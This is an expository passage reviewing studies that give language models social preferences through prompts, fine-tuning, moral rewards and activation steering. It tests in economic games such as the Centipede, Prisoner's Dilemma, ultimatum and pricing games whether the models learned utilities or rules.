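Researchers who study a finished model have to infer its motives from its choices. If they instead give a model a motive, through its prompt or further training, they know what they put in and can test where it affects the model's choices. A model that has learned a utility function should apply it to new payoffs, even in an unfamiliar game, while one that has learned a rule should follow it wherever the situation looks familiar, even if the payoffs now favor another choice.

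The training examples often fit both a changed utility and a decision rule. If mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff in every training game, a model trained to maximize the joint payoff may have learned only to cooperate. Researchers can test this by raising the temptation payoff until defecting against a cooperator gives a larger total than mutual cooperation, as in the earlier examples with Rose.

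### Giving a model someone's social value orientation

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the social value orientation of real people and had them play the Centipede Game. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either passes or ends the game by taking 75% of a pot and leaving the rest to the other player. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The first player can end the game with 30 points against her partner's 10, but if she passes, her partner can take 60 and leave her 20. If nobody has taken the pot after six turns, both players get nothing in one version of the game and 140 points each in the other.

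An earlier experiment had measured how 326 people played. For each profile in that sample, the prompt listed the person's six choices on the slider measure, the resulting angle and the name of its category, and told the model to act accordingly. Some prompts asked the model to play as the person, and others asked it to predict what the person would do. The table shows how often the models would take at two angles, estimated from curves that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models together.

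| Turn | If the player takes | If the last player passes | Takes at 0° | Takes at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 90 for self, 30 for partner | 0 each | 79% | 43% |
| Third | 90 for self, 30 for partner | 140 each | 78% | 26% |
| Last | 180 for self, 60 for partner | 0 each | 90% | 93% |
| Last | 180 for self, 60 for partner | 140 each | 59% | 28% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the payoff for passing. The models nearly always took when passing would have left both players with nothing, so their choices depended at least partly on the outcomes. If they had simply linked "prosocial" with passing, they would have passed in both versions.

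It is less clear whether the models respond to the angle itself or only to the category. The fitted curves don't settle this, because this type of curve always slopes smoothly, even if each model has just one way of playing for "individualistic" people and another for "prosocial" ones. A model that plays in only two ways could still be maximizing a utility function. On the last turn of the second version, a player who passes loses 40 points and her partner gains 80, so a perfect maximizer should switch from taking to passing when her weight on the partner's payoff reaches one-half. A better test would leave out the category names, compare angles such as 25° and 50° that both count as prosocial, and check whether the switching point moves when the payoffs change.

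The profiles brought the models' play closer to people's, reducing the average error by 25% in the first version and 36% in the second. But in the first version, tossing a coin at every turn would still have matched people's play better than six of the eight models did. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the second version, although it usually failed a comprehension test about the game.

When the models weren't given anyone's profile, their answers to the slider measure didn't predict how they played. Those answers also changed when Saponara and colleagues reversed the order of the options. The researchers conclude that a model can translate someone's preferences into choices without having stable preferences itself.

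Prompts can also state the formula outright. *IDEEA* (2026) compares weak instructions for the dictator game, such as "Imagine that you are a competitive person", with strong ones that tell the model to maximize its advantage over the other player. It treats the strong instructions as an artificial upper bound because they reveal how the answer will be judged. A model that obeys such a prompt shows that it can apply a preference when told to, as did the models that Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave personas. Vaguer descriptions may not be enough to make a model apply the preference. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was self-interested, or that it balanced self-interest with Kantian concerns, it cooperated at high rates and still responded little to the payoffs.

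### Training GPT-4o on two utility functions

Lu and colleagues trained two new versions of GPT-4o. One was meant to maximize only its own payoff, and the other to be *Homo moralis* with a Kantian weight of one-half. Each version learned from 400 sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs.

To compute the right answers, the researchers assumed that the other player would cooperate first 33% of the time, return cooperation 28% of the time and cooperate with a defector 11% of the time, which is what people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment expected of each other. In one example, the temptation payoff is 90, the reward 81, the punishment 38 and the sucker's payoff 34. A self-interested second mover always defects. A self-interested first mover expects

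cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2,

defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7,

so she cooperates. The training answer spelled out these steps. *Homo moralis* would also return cooperation here, because two players who did so would get 81 each, while two who cooperated first and defected second would average 62. For 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would give a different answer.

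They then tested both versions on the 18 games that GPT-4o had played before.

| | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: returns cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invests | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: shares the proceeds | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: proposes an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
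| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The best evidence for a learned utility comes from the Kantian version's play in one Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. It returned cooperation only 32% of the time there, compared with 100% in the other five. Its utility function favors this change, because two players who always return cooperation get 45 each, while two who cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second average 50. A rule of returning cooperation would not have produced the drop, and GPT-4o had returned cooperation in this game 90% of the time before training.

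The self-interested version's first moves look more like a memorized answer. It cooperated first every time, although defecting had a higher expected payoff in all six dilemmas given the beliefs it reported. Even with the beliefs used in training, cooperating first was best in only one of the six. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training included too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

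Both versions did worse in the games they hadn't trained on. A self-interested player in a trust game never shares, but the self-interested version shared about half the time. It also shared more often when sharing meant giving up more, 66–82% of the time when it could have kept 90 points and 24–40% when it could have kept 80. In the ultimatum game, it accepted every offer of 35 or 40 points and rejected every offer of 15, although rejecting left it with only 10. The Kantian version rejected nearly all the 15-point offers too. Neither utility function gives a reason to reject them, because accepting earns the player more, and two players who accept such offers also do better on average than two who reject them.

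Lu and colleagues fitted the earlier utility function to the new choices. The Kantian version had a Kantian weight of 0.41, close to the intended 0.5, but also a guilt weight of 0.44 that should have been zero. The self-interested version had a guilt weight of 0.22 and a Kantian weight of 0.17, and both should have been zero. GPT-4o's guilt weight was 0.61 before training, so training reduced it in both versions but did not eliminate it.

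### From matrix games to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars. In one scenario, the model imagines riding in a car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. All versions strongly favored saving more lives. The researchers then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy a car that always makes that choice.

| Passengers | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
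|---|---|---|---|
| The model and a family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| The model and a coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 |

The self-interested version's willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers was 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. Lu and colleagues interpret its answers as a response to personal stakes. But its own life was at stake in both cases, so a self-interested buyer should want the car in both, and the function used to train it gave no weight to relatives. The Kantian version's steady answers fit its training better, but GPT-4o's answers were nearly as steady before training.

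In a second application, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price in a single round, was 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and said that undercutting a rival brings more sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

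| | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The Kantian version charged the least. Its utility function predicts higher prices, although Lu and colleagues regard the result as consistent with its training. A Kantian seller asks what she would earn if her rival charged the same price, and she would earn the most at the monopoly price. With the experiment's demand formula, two sellers with a Kantian weight of one-half would settle at about 1.71 in a single round, well above the competitive price. The Kantian version charged less than 1.71 under both prompts, and less than the competitive price under one of them. It would have a Kantian reason to do so if it put itself in its customers' place, but the training examples had no customers. So training on one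 game changed the models' behavior in very different settings, though often not in the way the utility function predicts.

### Rewarding total payoffs or a norm

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a language model in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two moral rewards they had earlier given to simple learners: the total payoff, and a penalty for defecting against a cooperator. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned first.

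As with the simple learners, testing which reward a model has learned requires games where the two rewards favor different actions. Suppose action A meant cooperating during training and B meant defecting. In a new game, both players get 4 if they both choose B, 1 if they both choose A, and nothing if they differ. The total-payoff reward is highest when both choose B, but the norm forbids leaving A while the partner keeps choosing it. A model that had only learned to print the label "A" would stay there too, so an investigator also has to swap the labels. A model that has learned the norm should then switch to the action's new name, while one that has learned the label should keep printing "A".

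An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, argue that it is hard to establish that the model in Tennant and colleagues' study generalized, because it was trained for many steps and tested on games similar to the training games. They instead used 680 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who asks about duties and forbidden acts) and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action each time. An and Du then chose one theory and trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the same action Claude had chosen under that theory and for reasoning in that theory's style.

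On new dilemmas, with a prompt that didn't mention the theory, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after deontological training. The score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's agreement with the three theories, so it isn't the share of correct choices. The conversion can turn a small difference in agreement into a large difference in score. The first action was also the deontological choice in about 75% of the test dilemmas, so a model could do fairly well just by favoring the first action. Because the dilemmas contain no numerical payoffs, this kind of test can't show whether the utilitarian model would choose differently if the benefits shrank.

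Training on matrix games can affect behavior well beyond other matrix games. *Pedagogical Games* reports that a language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. Because those settings were so different from the games, the model is unlikely to have simply learned to choose a particular action label. But the effect appeared only after training on repeated public-goods games, where each contribution benefits a whole group, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The games also had to suit the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity may be easier to learn as a narrow rule about the partner's last move, but the result doesn't establish that this explains the difference.

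Developers can also combine rules with reasons. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, sets a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. For most other matters, it explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in a certain way, so that Claude can weigh those reasons in situations nobody foresaw. This is what Anthropic intends, and we can't tell from the document whether a trained model weighs the reasons or has learned further rules from them.

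### Steering a model toward generosity

Researchers can also make a model more generous by changing its internal activity while it answers, which they call steering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They first asked it to divide $100 as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". On average, it gave away 49% when described as generous, 22% when described as selfish, and 46% with neither description.

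They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many simpler features, to find 2,048 features that differed consistently between the two prompts. Copying those features' values from the generous run into the selfish one increased giving, and copying in the other direction reduced it. They also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add or subtract under a neutral prompt.

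The adjustment also worked in games that weren't used to find it. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16% of its money. It sent 43% when Zhang and colleagues steered it toward generosity and 3% when they steered it toward selfishness. Its answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment wasn't simply making numbers larger.

This could mean that steering raises the weight the model puts on the other player's payoff, or that it strengthens the model's preference for equality or for giving in general. These possibilities lead to different amounts given when the experimenter multiplies each gift before passing it on. The table shows how much of $100 three givers would hand over.

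| Each $1 given becomes | Weighs both payoffs equally | Wants equal payoffs | Always gives half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0 | $80 | $50 |
| $4 | $100 | $20 | $50 |

Zhang and colleagues found that steering toward generosity increased giving in both cases. The results were similar when the recipient got as little as 10 cents for each dollar given. Someone who puts a fixed weight on the recipient's payoff would give at that rate only if she valued the recipient's money more than ten times as much as her own. A moderate increase in that weight therefore can't explain the result, but a stronger wish for equality or a general tendency to give could.

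The ultimatum game results fit a preference for equality better than concern for the other player's payoff. Steering the model toward generosity made it offer more as a proposer, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. Greater concern for the proposer's payoff should have lowered that minimum, since rejecting an offer hurts both players. Some of the features that Zhang and colleagues associated with fairness also made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, which supports the same interpretation.

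Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a different pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They built their adjustment from altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas, not from a game. It raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 of its $100. A giver who only wanted equal payoffs would stop at $50, so this adjustment seems to do more than promote equality.

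Steering the model strongly away from altruism increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Steering therefore doesn't behave like adjusting a single weight on the other player's payoff, since lowering that weight should make the model steadily less generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model. Very strong steering also made its answers less coherent, which could explain part of the reversal.

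Steering sometimes changed the model's words more than its choices. In a game where the model had previously cost the other player $100, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings that another model gave its answers, but raised the compensation it offered by only half. A separate adjustment for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving toward a player who had betrayed it, but the model trusted that player with less money. It described small amounts, around $30, as a careful way to rebuild confidence.

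Sun and Zhang also built an adjustment for how altruistic the model expects others to be. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the original altruism adjustment did, which suggests that the model represents its own generosity and other players' generosity at least partly separately. Researchers could use the two adjustments to lower a model's expectations of others while leaving its own altruism mostly unchanged, and test whether it still cooperates with a partner it expects to defect.
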